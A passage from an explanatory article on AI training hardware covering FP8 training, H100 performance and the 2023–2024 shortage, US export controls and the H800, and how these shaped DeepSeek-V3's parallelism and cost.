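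On the H100, a group of 128 threads can also start a multiplication on the tensor cores and do other work until the result is ready. This requires new instructions, so programs written for the A100 still run but use the old ones. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) reports that the old instructions reached more than 95% of peak on the A100 but averaged only 62.9% on Hopper, the H100's generation. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) measured 95% on Hopper with the new instructions. Moving old code from an A100 to an H100 would therefore make its multiplications about 2.1 times as fast, compared with about 3.2 times if the code used the new instructions.

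Attention needed more extensive changes. It consists of two matrix multiplications with a softmax between them. The softmax turns scores into weights by computing an exponential for each score. The H100 computes exponentials about 250 times more slowly than it multiplies in BF16. In Shah and colleagues' example, attention needs 512 FLOP of multiplication for each exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. If the tensor cores wait for the exponentials, they are idle for a third of the time.

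FlashAttention-3, by Shah and colleagues, alternates between two groups of threads, so that one computes exponentials while the tensor cores do the other's multiplications. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 TFLOP/s. With further changes, the program reached up to 740 TFLOP/s, or 75% of peak. FlashAttention-2, designed around the A100, reached only 35% of peak on the H100. FlashAttention-3 came out in July 2024, more than two years after Nvidia announced the H100.

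### How FP8 training works

FP8 training mainly uses eight bits for the inputs of large matrix multiplications. In the forward pass, one multiplication works like this:

1. The software finds the largest absolute value in each of the two matrices, the weights and the activations.
2. It multiplies each matrix by a scaling factor, which is 448 divided by that largest value. The largest entry then lands at the top of the range of E4M3, the FP8 layout with four exponent bits.
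3. It rounds every entry to the nearest FP8 value.
4. The tensor cores multiply the rounded matrices and add up the products in higher precision.
5. The software divides the result by both scaling factors and stores it in BF16.

The backward pass handles its two multiplications the same way, except that gradients usually use E5M2, the layout with five exponent bits. The optimiser then updates a copy of the weights in 16 or 32 bits. After each update, the software rounds these weights to FP8 again, as *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) describes. Normalisation and softmax also stay in higher precision. Most recipes use higher precision too for the multiplications inside attention and in the output layer, which turns the last vectors into predictions.

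Scaling is necessary because the range of FP8 is narrow. The smallest positive value in E4M3 is about 0.002, so a weight of 0.0009 would round to zero. If the largest weight in the matrix is 0.07, scaling it to E4M3's maximum of 448 requires a factor of 448 / 0.07 = 6,400, and the small weight becomes 5.76. The nearest FP8 value is 6. Dividing 6 by 6,400 gives 0.00094, an error of about 4%.

FP16 training needs only one scaling factor, applied to the loss. Nvidia's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine* explains that a single factor doesn't work for FP8 because FP8's range can cover any one tensor (an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix) but not all of them at once. Each tensor therefore gets its own factor.

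Calculating these factors takes time because the chip has to read each tensor twice, first to find the largest value and then to scale and round, according to Nvidia's *FP8 Current Scaling*. Nvidia's *FP8 Delayed Scaling* describes an alternative that calculates the factor from the largest values in recent training steps, which saves one of the reads. If the numbers suddenly grow, however, the old factor is too big and the largest values no longer fit in the range, so the software has to clip them to the maximum.

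The Transformer Engine, Nvidia's software for FP8, handles the scaling. Nvidia said in its 2022 announcement that the engine chooses between FP8 and 16-bit formats for each layer. But in the published library, engineers decide which parts of the model may use FP8.

### What goes wrong in FP8

In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022), Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues at Nvidia, Arm and Intel tested FP8 training on GPT-style models with up to 175 billion parameters. They simulated FP8 by rounding numbers to FP8 values and then doing the arithmetic in 16 bits. The models did about as well as those trained in 16 bits, although the comparison for the largest model stopped 75% of the way through training.

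They also tested a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters without separate scaling factors. In BF16, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.19. When only the inputs to matrix multiplications were in FP8, perplexity stayed about the same for several choices of a single shared scaling factor. When the vectors passed from layer to layer were also in FP8, perplexity rose to 12.59. Using separate factors brought it back down to 10.44.

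A scaling factor for each tensor doesn't help if a few values are far larger than the rest. If one activation is 100,000 times the typical size, scaling it to 448 puts a typical activation at 0.0045, where E4M3 can represent only multiples of about 0.002, so most of the information is lost. Large language models develop such outliers, which can grow as training continues.

This may be what happened with Apertus, an open Swiss model. Its developers switched the training of the 8-billion-parameter version to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training became 26% faster, with a minor increase in the loss. Training was stable for about 300 billion tokens, but then the loss rose substantially, and the team went back to the earlier state and finished without FP8.

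In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025) also used FP8 for the multiplications inside attention. All the existing model designs they tried diverged (the loss rose and didn't recover). A Llama-style model with 390 million parameters diverged after 0.7 billion tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter one after 1.1 billion, and an 8-billion-parameter one after 6.6 billion. If larger models do diverge later, a short test can't show that a long run is safe. Hernández-Cano and colleagues changed the design to suppress outliers and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 420 billion tokens without trouble, but they trained their 8-billion-parameter model on only 20 billion.

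Other papers also suggest that FP8 leaves less room for error. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports that standard 13-billion-parameter models didn't converge properly in FP8, while models with a modified design did. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) found that stable FP8 training is possible, but fewer combinations of settings work as well as they do in BF16.

### How much faster FP8 is

The tensor cores are twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, but switching to FP8 speeds up a whole training run much less. *μnit Scaling* measured a gain of 25 to 33% for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, slightly more than Nvidia's Transformer Engine gave. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured 34 to 40% for models with 8 billion parameters, but only 15 to 18% at 1.5 billion, where matrix multiplications take up less of the time.

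If FP8 doubles the speed of a share p of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p/2)

If the multiplications that can run in FP8 take up half of the training time, doubling their speed makes training 1.33 times as fast. Even if they take up 80%, the speed-up is only 1.67 times, and the time spent finding scaling factors and rounding reduces it further.

A larger gain requires using FP8 for more than multiplication. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this in *FP8-LM*, a Microsoft system that also uses FP8 to store gradients and one of the optimiser's two averages, and to send gradients between GPUs. They found that the other average needed 16 bits, because squaring small gradients gives numbers too small for FP8. The weights the optimiser updates also needed 16 bits. By their count, this reduces training memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 6, so a GPT-3-sized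 model would need 14 H100s instead of 35 before counting activations. On H100s, a model of that size trained 75% faster with FP8-LM than in BF16 with Megatron-LM, and 37% faster than with the Transformer Engine. These figures imply that the Transformer Engine alone was about 28% faster than BF16, which is close to the other measurements.

When many GPUs add up their gradients in FP8, small values become zero if each GPU divides its gradients by the number of GPUs first, and the sums can exceed FP8's range if the division comes afterwards. Peng and colleagues use a common scaling factor for all the GPUs and halve it if more than 0.001% of the values reach the maximum.

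Meta trained Llama 3 in BF16, while the Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the multiplications in DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added hardware support for MXFP8, which has a separate scaling factor for every block of 32 values, so an outlier affects only its own block. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) recommends E4M3 even for gradients, because E5M2 was clearly worse in a test on a model with 8 billion parameters.

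### Nvidia's claims and the first benchmarks

Nvidia advertised "up to 9X" faster training for the H100. According to its September 2022 datasheet, the figure was a projection for a mixture-of-experts model with 395 billion parameters and a dataset of 1 trillion tokens. On 8,000 GPUs, training would take 20 hours instead of seven days, a factor of 8.4.

The two clusters in this comparison also had different networks. The A100s used InfiniBand between servers, while the H100s used the NVLink Switch System, which extends NVLink from eight GPUs to as many as 256. This system wasn't yet available when Nvidia announced the H100. It especially helps mixture-of-experts models, because expert parallelism involves so much traffic between chips. According to a later Nvidia datasheet, H100s with InfiniBand would be five times as fast as A100s, and the larger NVLink network would raise this to nine times.

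Nvidia projects a gain of up to four times for GPT-3. That is about 1.26 times the BF16 ratio of 3.2, and FP8 adds roughly the same factor in the tests above. The fourfold figure is a much better guide than the ninefold one for a lab training an ordinary model in eight-GPU servers.

The first public measurements came in November 2022 from MLPerf, a benchmark in which companies train a fixed set of models as fast as they can. Nvidia reported that H100s were up to 6.7 times as fast as A100s had been in their first MLPerf results. By the same comparison, the A100s themselves were now 2.5 times as fast, thanks to better software. If both figures come from the same test, the H100's lead at that point was:

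6.7 / 2.5 ≈ 2.7

This is below the BF16 ratio, even though Nvidia credited part of the H100's result to the Transformer Engine. But the H100's software was new and could still improve, as the A100's had. The language model in the benchmark was BERT, which has a few hundred million parameters and fits easily on one chip, so the results are weak evidence of how the H100 performs on models that have to be split across dozens of GPUs.

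### The same run on both chips

Consider a training run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.8 times the reported total for GPT-4. On 16,384 chips at 40% MFU in BF16, it would take:

A100: 3.8 × 10^25 / (16,384 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 86,400) ≈ 215 days

H100: 3.8 × 10^25 / (16,384 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 86,400) ≈ 68 days

With an FP8 gain of 30%, the H100 run would take 52 days. But an H100 is harder to keep busy than an A100, and if MFU in BF16 fell to 30%, the run would take 90 days. Even then, the H100 cluster would finish in less than half the A100 cluster's time.

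The H100s would draw more power but use less energy over the whole run. At their power limits, the A100s would draw 6.6 megawatts and use 34 gigawatt-hours. The H100s would draw 11.5 megawatts, so the lab would need a larger power supply, but they would use 19 gigawatt-hours. Their shorter run would also have fewer interruptions. At the rate the BLOOM team saw, the A100 run would have between 1,300 and 2,600 GPU failures. If H100s failed equally often per day, their run would have 400 to 800.

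A lab would have little reason to start the 215-day run on A100s. It would take almost twice as long as BLOOM's training, and a lab that expected H100s within 147 days could wait for them and finish no later. Finishing in 68 days on A100s would require about 52,000 of them, several times as many as in ByteDance's cluster and twice as many as reported for GPT-4.

The lab could instead keep the length of the run fixed and train a larger model. In 95 days, the middle of the range reported for GPT-4, the A100 cluster could do 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat less than GPT-4's reported total. The H100 cluster could do 5.3 × 10^25, about two and a half times that total. Split equally between parameters and training tokens, the extra computation would increase each by a factor of about 1.8, so a model with 175 billion parameters could grow to about 310 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, each copy of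 the model would then need at least 63 chips instead of 35, because the H100 has no more memory than the 80 GB A100.

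## The H100 shortage of 2023 and 2024

In the example above, a lab that expected H100s within 147 days had no reason to start a 215-day run on A100s. But at the end of 2023, the wait for an H100 server from Dell in Taiwan was about 40 weeks, or 280 days. A lab that already had 16,384 A100s would have finished the run on them more than four months sooner than on newly ordered H100s. By April 2024 the wait had fallen to 8 to 12 weeks, and waiting for H100s made sense again.

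### From wafer to server

An H100 combines a processor and stacks of memory, which are made separately. TSMC makes the processor at a plant in Tainan, Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that it does so roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships. The estimate is for chips produced in 2025, some of which still used the H100's manufacturing process.

Nearly all of the memory came from SK Hynix, a South Korean company. Each HBM stack has eight memory chips on top of a controller, with vertical connections through the silicon. The H100 has room for six stacks but uses five, each with 16 GB, and a blank piece of silicon fills the sixth place. According to TrendForce's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024), HBM takes more than two quarters from the first wafer to final packaging, and its yield is 20 to 30% lower than that of ordinary server memory. SK Hynix therefore has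 to start on an H100's memory well before TSMC starts on the processor.

TSMC then joins the processor and memory in an advanced packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Each HBM stack has a connection 1,024 bits wide, 16 times as wide as an ordinary memory module's, and a circuit board can't hold that many wires so close together. CoWoS instead places the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) gives two reasons interposers are hard to make. Interposers are only 100 microns thick, so large ones can crack. They are also bigger than the 26 × 33 mm area that chipmaking tools can print at once, so TSMC has to stitch several prints together. Epoch AI puts the packaging step about eight weeks before shipment.

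*Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023) describes the rest of the chip's route to customers. Foxconn builds the packaged chip into a module. Wistron mounts eight modules on a board with four NVLink switches and a cooling system, and Nvidia sells the board to a server maker such as Supermicro. The server maker builds the rest of the machine and often helps install it in a data centre. In the paper's example, which deliberately exaggerates the delays, Nvidia places its order in March and ships the boards in July. Supermicro may not book the sale until October, and CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, can start renting the servers to customers in November.

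An H100 took about six months to go from the start of production to being ready for sale, according to *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), an account based largely on conversations with cloud executives. A start-up that ordered 5,000 in August 2023 could expect access to some after four or five months and to the rest after about six.

### Why packaging was the limit

TSMC had spare wafer production capacity in 2023 because sales of PCs and smartphones were weak. According to Patel and colleagues, the production lines for the H100's family of processes were running at less than 70% of capacity. Nvidia ordered processors long before anyone could package them, and TSMC stored the almost finished wafers until packaging capacity became available.

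On TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held on 20 July, chief executive C. C. Wei said the company had no problem making enough chips but that CoWoS capacity was "very tight". AI processors for servers brought in only about 6% of TSMC's revenue, so even a large increase in orders needed few extra wafers relative to TSMC's total output. AI already accounted for most of the demand for packaging and HBM, where there was no declining phone business to free up capacity. Epoch AI found the same imbalance in 2025, when the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM supply but only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production.

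TSMC opened a large new packaging plant in June 2023, but most of it still needed equipment. Wei expected CoWoS capacity to double in 2024 and the shortage to ease towards the end of that year. But in September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and that relief would take a year and a half, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Prediction* (2023).

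The expansion seems to have gone faster than planned. According to July 2023 reports collected by 3D InCites (2023), TSMC would expand its CoWoS capacity from 8,000 wafers a month to 11,000 by the end of the year and at most 16,600 by the end of 2024. Epoch AI, using later industry estimates, puts capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 a year later. TSMC doesn't publish these figures, so part of the difference may come from how people estimated them.

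More packaging capacity would have helped only if there was also enough memory to package. SK Hynix had sold all of its 2024 production of the latest HBM by October 2023 (Tsai and Lin, *SK Hynix 2024 HBM3/3E capacities completely snapped up*) and almost all of its 2025 production by May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). By 2026, memory and processor wafers had replaced packaging as the main limits (SemiAnalysis).

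### Waiting times and prices

In July 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had sold out of H100s until the first quarter of 2024. DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that supply would rise every quarter through the next year and that the company had approved more suppliers for manufacturing steps such as CoWoS packaging. Waits still got longer, and the research firm Omdia put them at 36 to 52 weeks for H100 servers that autumn, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*.

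Waits for H100s fell quickly in early 2024. TrendForce's *Dell Taiwan Highlights Significant Improvement in GPU Supply Times* (2024) reports that the improvement began in February, after the CoWoS expansion, and that some of Dell's competitors had been quoting up to 52 weeks. The bank UBS saw waits fall from 8–11 months to three or four, though Tom's Hardware notes that H100s Nvidia could no longer sell in China may have contributed to the drop. TrendForce's estimate for the whole market fell from 40–50 weeks to less than 16 in the second quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #H100*. The shortage therefore eased well before TSMC had predicted. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) came closer, forecasting in July that it would last through the second quarter of 2024.

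Some buyers still couldn't get enough H100s after waits shortened. In February 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected demand to exceed supply all year, CIO Dive reported. Some companies were reselling H100s or cutting orders, while labs training their own large models, including OpenAI, remained short, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*. Later that year, some server makers still faced waits of up to 20 weeks, which TrendForce attributes to Nvidia's allocation system.

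Pascal put the price of a well-equipped eight-GPU server at $360,000 to $380,000 in August 2023, or $45,000 to $47,500 for each H100 and its share of the machine. Nvidia's own eight-GPU server cost $460,000, including $100,000 for compulsory support. A single H100 originally sold for around $33,000, and second-hand ones went for $40,000 to $51,000 on eBay, according to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*. If some buyers were willing to pay 20 to 55% above the original price, Nvidia could probably have charged more, at least for small orders.

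There is less evidence on rental prices. An undated list, *H100 GPU Cloud Availability and Pricing*, shows the rate at two GPU clouds, Lambda and FluidStack, falling from $2.40 to $1.99 an hour. At $2.40, an H100 would have to be rented out continuously for more than two years to bring in $45,000, before electricity and other costs. This may be why start-ups were signing three-year contracts with GPU clouds. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found customers in 2026 renewing H100 contracts at the same rates as two or three years earlier.

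### Who got the chips

Meta and Microsoft bought the most, as many as 150,000 H100s each in 2023 by Omdia's estimate, and Google bought considerably fewer. Cloud companies as a group made up about 65% of the demand for high-end AI servers that year, according to TrendForce figures in TechPowerUp. For smaller buyers, the best public numbers are Pascal's from August 2023, which he calls "ballparks and guessing":

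| Company | H100s in August 2023 | H100s wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 10,000–40,000 | 30,000 |
| Google | about 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Oracle | similar to Microsoft | 30,000 |
| Amazon | no estimate | 30,000 |
| CoreWeave | 35,000–40,000, including bookings | see next row |
| All smaller GPU clouds | no estimate | 100,000 |
| Meta | no estimate | 25,000 to over 100,000 |
| OpenAI | rented from Microsoft | 50,000 |
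| Inflection | well over 3,500 | 22,000 |
| Anthropic, Mistral, Character, Helsing | no estimate | 10,000 each |

Pascal totals the right-hand column at about 432,000 H100s, worth $15 billion, a sum that works only with the figure of 100,000 for Meta. The total looks too low, even though it counts some chips twice, once for the cloud that buys them and once for the lab that rents them. Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold nearly half a million A100s and H100s in one quarter that autumn, and at the end of that quarter buyers were still waiting most of a year for H100s. Some of those orders may have come from companies that didn't need the chips yet. One cloud executive told Pascal that scarcity was making GPUs look like a competitive advantage, which led companies to hoard them and made the scarcity worse.

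The number of H100s a company had made a large difference to what it could train. Over 95 days at 40% MFU in BF16, 1,000 H100s can do about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is ten times GPT-3's total but less than a sixth of the total reported for GPT-4. In the same time, 10,000 H100s could do one and a half times GPT-4's reported total, and Inflection's 22,000 could do more than three times that total. At the server prices above, 22,000 H100s cost about $1 billion.

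### How Nvidia allocated them

Nvidia set an allocation for each customer. According to Pascal, it also wanted to know who would use the chips. A cloud company that asked for 10,000 H100s for its general business might not get them, but if it named an AI start-up that Nvidia liked as the user, Nvidia could provide them on top of the company's normal allocation. A large order with money up front also helped.

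Pascal also suspected that Nvidia favoured clouds that weren't designing competing chips. He labelled this speculation, but CoreWeave's position is consistent with it. CoreWeave had no AI chip of its own, Nvidia had invested in it, and by Pascal's count it was getting more H100s than Google's cloud business. Inflection, another company Nvidia had invested in, was using a large H100 cluster at CoreWeave. Nvidia may instead have wanted more competition among clouds so that it would depend less on a few giant customers.

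On Nvidia's earnings call in February 2024, an analyst asked about fairness. Huang answered, "We allocate fairly," and said that the company also tried not to send chips to data centres that weren't ready for them, but he gave no formula, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. He also said that Nvidia often brought a cloud company both an allocation and a customer to use it, which he called a "twofer". That fits Pascal's account of the named user. In *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, Robison (2024) points out that Nvidia needed customers to believe Huang, because those who suspected favouritism might order more than they needed or turn to rivals such as AMD.

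In 2023, Nvidia executive Charlie Boyle played down the H100 shortage, saying that cloud providers had already sold much of their capacity in advance. For a start-up looking for a few thousand H100s, this had much the same effect as a shortage. SemiAnalysis rejected the common explanation that Dell gained business from CoreWeave, Tesla and xAI in 2024 because Nvidia favoured it when allocating GPUs, since customers could by then get GPU servers from either Dell or its rival Supermicro.

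### What the shortage delayed

The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that a lack of GPUs was delaying its short-term plans. Pascal lists these plans as fine-tuning (letting customers adapt a model with their own data), reserved capacity for large customers, a version of the model that could take in 32,000 tokens at once, and models that handle images as well as text. Altman said of OpenAI's users, "We'd love it if they use it less because we don't have enough GPUs." In July 2023, Patel and colleagues also reported that the shortage was holding back the long-text and image features.

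All of these were products for customers, and the delays came mostly from a lack of chips to run finished models. Altman said OpenAI was also short of chips for training, but that he would rather have more for running models. It is harder to show that the chip shortage delayed a particular training run. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, wrote that the shortage was limiting model training in ways outsiders couldn't see.

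The shortage may have delayed the training of GPT-5. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI hadn't started training it, and Elon Musk guessed that it might need 30,000 to 50,000 H100s. By Pascal's estimates, Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI, had at most 40,000 that August, and OpenAI also had to serve ChatGPT's users. A run of that size would have taken most of Microsoft's H100s, or more than it had. But Musk's figure was an outsider's guess, and a lab may have other reasons to put off a large run, such as unfinished research.

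The shortage also affected Microsoft. An anonymous source told Pascal that Microsoft was rationing GPUs among its employees, who had to queue for them. In its 2023 annual report, the company warned investors that it might fail to get the infrastructure it needed, and VentureBeat notes that the new wording mentioned GPUs.

### Better algorithms

Labs that couldn't get more chips could still gain a lot by using the ones they had more efficiently. In ByteDance's largest benchmark, switching its training software from Megatron-LM to MegaScale gave the same speedup as adding 34% more chips. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, on a trillion tokens. That took about a quarter of GPT-3's computation, a bigger saving than switching from the A100 to the H100, which was 3.2 times as fast. Smaller labs in 2023 could therefore build more than one would expect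 from their chips alone.

But these examples don't show that scarcity made labs more inventive. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, before the worst of the shortage, and had about 21,000 A100s by Pascal's count. ByteDance had more than 10,000 GPUs for a single run. Both companies also published their methods, so labs with more chips could use them too. A lab with three times as many H100s as another can still do about three times as much computation when both use the same methods.

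Testing ways to save computing time also takes chips. Some problems, such as those with FP8, may appear only late in a training run, so a lab with only enough chips for short trials might miss them and then lose weeks of scarce computing time.

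## Export controls, the H800 and the design of DeepSeek-V3

During the shortage, most labs could get H100s if they paid enough and waited, but Chinese labs could not legally buy them without a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, had restricted sales of Nvidia's fastest chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for Chinese customers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 is the clearest documented case of hardware shaping a model's design, because DeepSeek's engineers have explained the influence in unusual detail.

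### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that met two conditions at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise these as a link bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s and a "total processing performance" (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP is a chip's peak dense speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the format:

A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation. Choosing BF16 or FP8 makes almost no difference to it, because halving the bits doubles the speed. The A100 is just over the TPP limit and exactly at the bandwidth limit.

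A chip was legal to sell unless it met both conditions, so Nvidia reduced the bandwidth of the links between chips. The A800 and H800 calculate as fast as the A100 and H100 in the number formats used for AI, but their NVLink bandwidth is only 400 GB/s. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but not for training language models.

In October 2023, BIS removed the bandwidth condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under the controls. Both chips exceeded it. The new rule also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, the TPP per square millimetre of silicon, was 5.92 or more. Without this test, Nvidia could have sold the same computing power as a larger number of small chips. Half an A100 would have a TPP of only about 2,500, but the same density as the whole chip, about 6.0.

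Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, therefore had to be slower at arithmetic. It does 148 TFLOP/s in BF16, for a TPP of 2,368. A second, lower set of limits starts at 2,400 for chips of its density, so the H20 fell just below the threshold and was legal to export.

| Chip | BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | TPP | NVLink (GB/s) | Outside the 2022 limits? | Outside the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
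| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | no | no |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | yes | no |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | no | no |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | yes | no |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | yes | yes |

### Why DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism

The H800's NVLink carries 200 GB/s in each direction, compared with 450 GB/s on the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed DeepSeek could reach in practice at about 160 GB/s.

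The slower NVLink hurts tensor parallelism most. When eight chips share a GPT-3-sized model, the NVLink traffic for each text takes 9 milliseconds on H100s but 21 on H800s, or 26 at the speed DeepSeek reached. The arithmetic takes only 35 milliseconds, and the chips can't easily overlap it with the traffic because each layer has to wait for the exchange. The same limit did less harm to the A800, where the traffic also takes 21 milliseconds but the arithmetic takes 110.

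DeepSeek therefore trained V3 without tensor parallelism. Engineers usually need it to fit large layers into memory, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and almost all of its 671 billion parameters are in experts small enough to fit whole on a GPU. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each layer had 256 experts, so each GPU held four.

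The rest of the model still had to fit in memory without being split. DeepSeek divided the optimiser state among GPUs, as in the first stage of ZeRO, and stored the optimiser's two averages in BF16 instead of a 32-bit format. The GPUs also recomputed some steps that take little computation, such as normalisation, during the backward pass.

### At most four servers per token

Expert parallelism replaced one communication problem with another, because it requires sending tokens between servers. V3's router sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, and those experts can be on any of the eight servers. That traffic goes over InfiniBand, at 50 GB/s per GPU in theory and about 40 GB/s in practice.

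A token's vector has about 7,000 entries. DeepSeek sends it to the experts in FP8 (7 kilobytes) and returns the result in BF16 (14 kilobytes). At 40 GB/s, transferring this data to and from one server takes a card about half a microsecond. Eight servers would take about 4.2 microseconds. The forward arithmetic for one token in one layer takes about 3 microseconds at the average speed of DeepSeek's run, so the network would be the bottleneck.

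DeepSeek changed the router so that no token goes to more than four servers, which cuts the worst case to 2.1 microseconds. The router gives every expert a score for each token. It then adds the two highest scores on each server, picks the four servers with the highest sums, and chooses the eight highest-scoring experts on those four. If the router chose eight experts at random with no limit, they would be on 5.3 servers on average, so the typical saving is smaller than the worst-case saving.

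A token that needs several experts on one server is sent to that server over InfiniBand only once. One GPU receives it and passes copies to the others over NVLink. NVLink is about 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand on these servers, so it can deliver a token to 3.2 experts in the time InfiniBand takes to bring it to the server. DeepSeek calculated that V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token instead of eight without increasing communication time.

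The four-server limit is part of the model itself, since a token must sometimes use a lower-scoring expert when a better one is on a fifth server. The export rules explain only part of this limit, which Zhao and colleagues present as an adaptation to the H800. Servers with H100s commonly use InfiniBand cards of the same speed, so a lab with H100s would also have had a reason to limit traffic between servers. DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism follows much more directly from the H800's slower NVLink.

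### DualPipe

Even with this limit, communication between servers took about as long as the arithmetic, so GPUs that did the two in turn would have been idle about half the time.

DeepSeek's solution was a pipeline schedule called DualPipe. Each GPU works on two microbatches at once, one in the forward pass and the other in the backward pass. DualPipe splits the work into computing attention, sending vectors to the experts, running the experts, and returning their results. While vectors from one microbatch cross the network, the tensor cores process the other.

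DualPipe also feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends, so the GPUs at the far end can start work immediately. Each GPU has to store the weights for two stages, one for each direction, but this takes little extra memory because the experts are spread over so many GPUs. Like the schedule from Qi and colleagues, DualPipe postpones computing the gradients for a stage's own weights to fill idle time. For 16 stages, and a backward pass that takes twice as long as a forward pass, DeepSeek's formulas give an idle time of 14 forward passes through one stage, compared with 45 for an ordinary schedule.

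Zhao and colleagues measured the result on the full cluster. A training step took 19.9 seconds. The GPUs spent about 14 seconds of it in the phase where forward and backward work overlap, and were idle in the pipeline for 2.1 seconds, or 10% of the step.

Overlapping communication with computation takes up some of the H800's ordinary processing blocks, because the chip has no separate hardware for passing data between InfiniBand and NVLink. DeepSeek assigned 20 of the 132 blocks to communication, so about 15% of the chip wasn't available for the model's arithmetic.

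### FP8 in V3

For V3's FP8 multiplications, DeepSeek used a separate scaling factor for every 128 activations and every 128 × 128 block of weights, which limits the effect of outliers.

The team also found that the H800's tensor cores keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this produced errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial sums out of the tensor cores after every 128 products and adds them in 32 bits. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss from FP8 training stayed within 0.25% of the loss from BF16 training.

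Zhao and colleagues attribute the precision problem to Nvidia's Hopper chips in general, so the H100 has it too. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in response to the export rules, but its use of FP8 wasn't a response in the same way. FP8 did reduce network traffic, since sending vectors to the experts in FP8 takes half as many bytes as in BF16.

### Computation, GPU-hours and cost

V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter gives 222 billion FLOP (GFLOP) per training token. Zhao and colleagues report about 250 GFLOP, which includes attention scoring for texts of 4,096 tokens. They report 2,448 GFLOP, almost ten times as much, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token).

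DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 54 days, using 250 GFLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total. At the same number of FLOP per second, the cluster would have taken about 530 days to train a dense model with 405 billion parameters on the same tokens.

The cluster's MFU was 39%, measured against the BF16 peak. ByteDance had reached 55% on more than 12,000 A100-generation GPUs without FP8, although its benchmark model was dense and so easier to split across GPUs. DeepSeek didn't get an exceptional amount of work out of each chip. V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed little arithmetic per token.

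| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, close to what GPU clouds were charging for H100s. DeepSeek says the total covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. One of those experiments tested FP8 on a model similar to DeepSeek-V2, which takes 155 GFLOP per token. Training that model twice on a trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once in BF16, would take about 8% as much computation as V3's main run.

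A calculation based on GPU-hours also leaves out salaries, the cost of collecting data, and the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. Buying 2,048 GPUs would have cost $92 million to $97 million at the server prices that Pascal reported for H100s in 2023, far more than renting them for two months.

The $5.6 million figure can fairly be compared with the cost of another lab's final training run if both are calculated the same way. It is a poor measure of what a company needs to spend to be able to build such a model.

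### From the H20 to the H200

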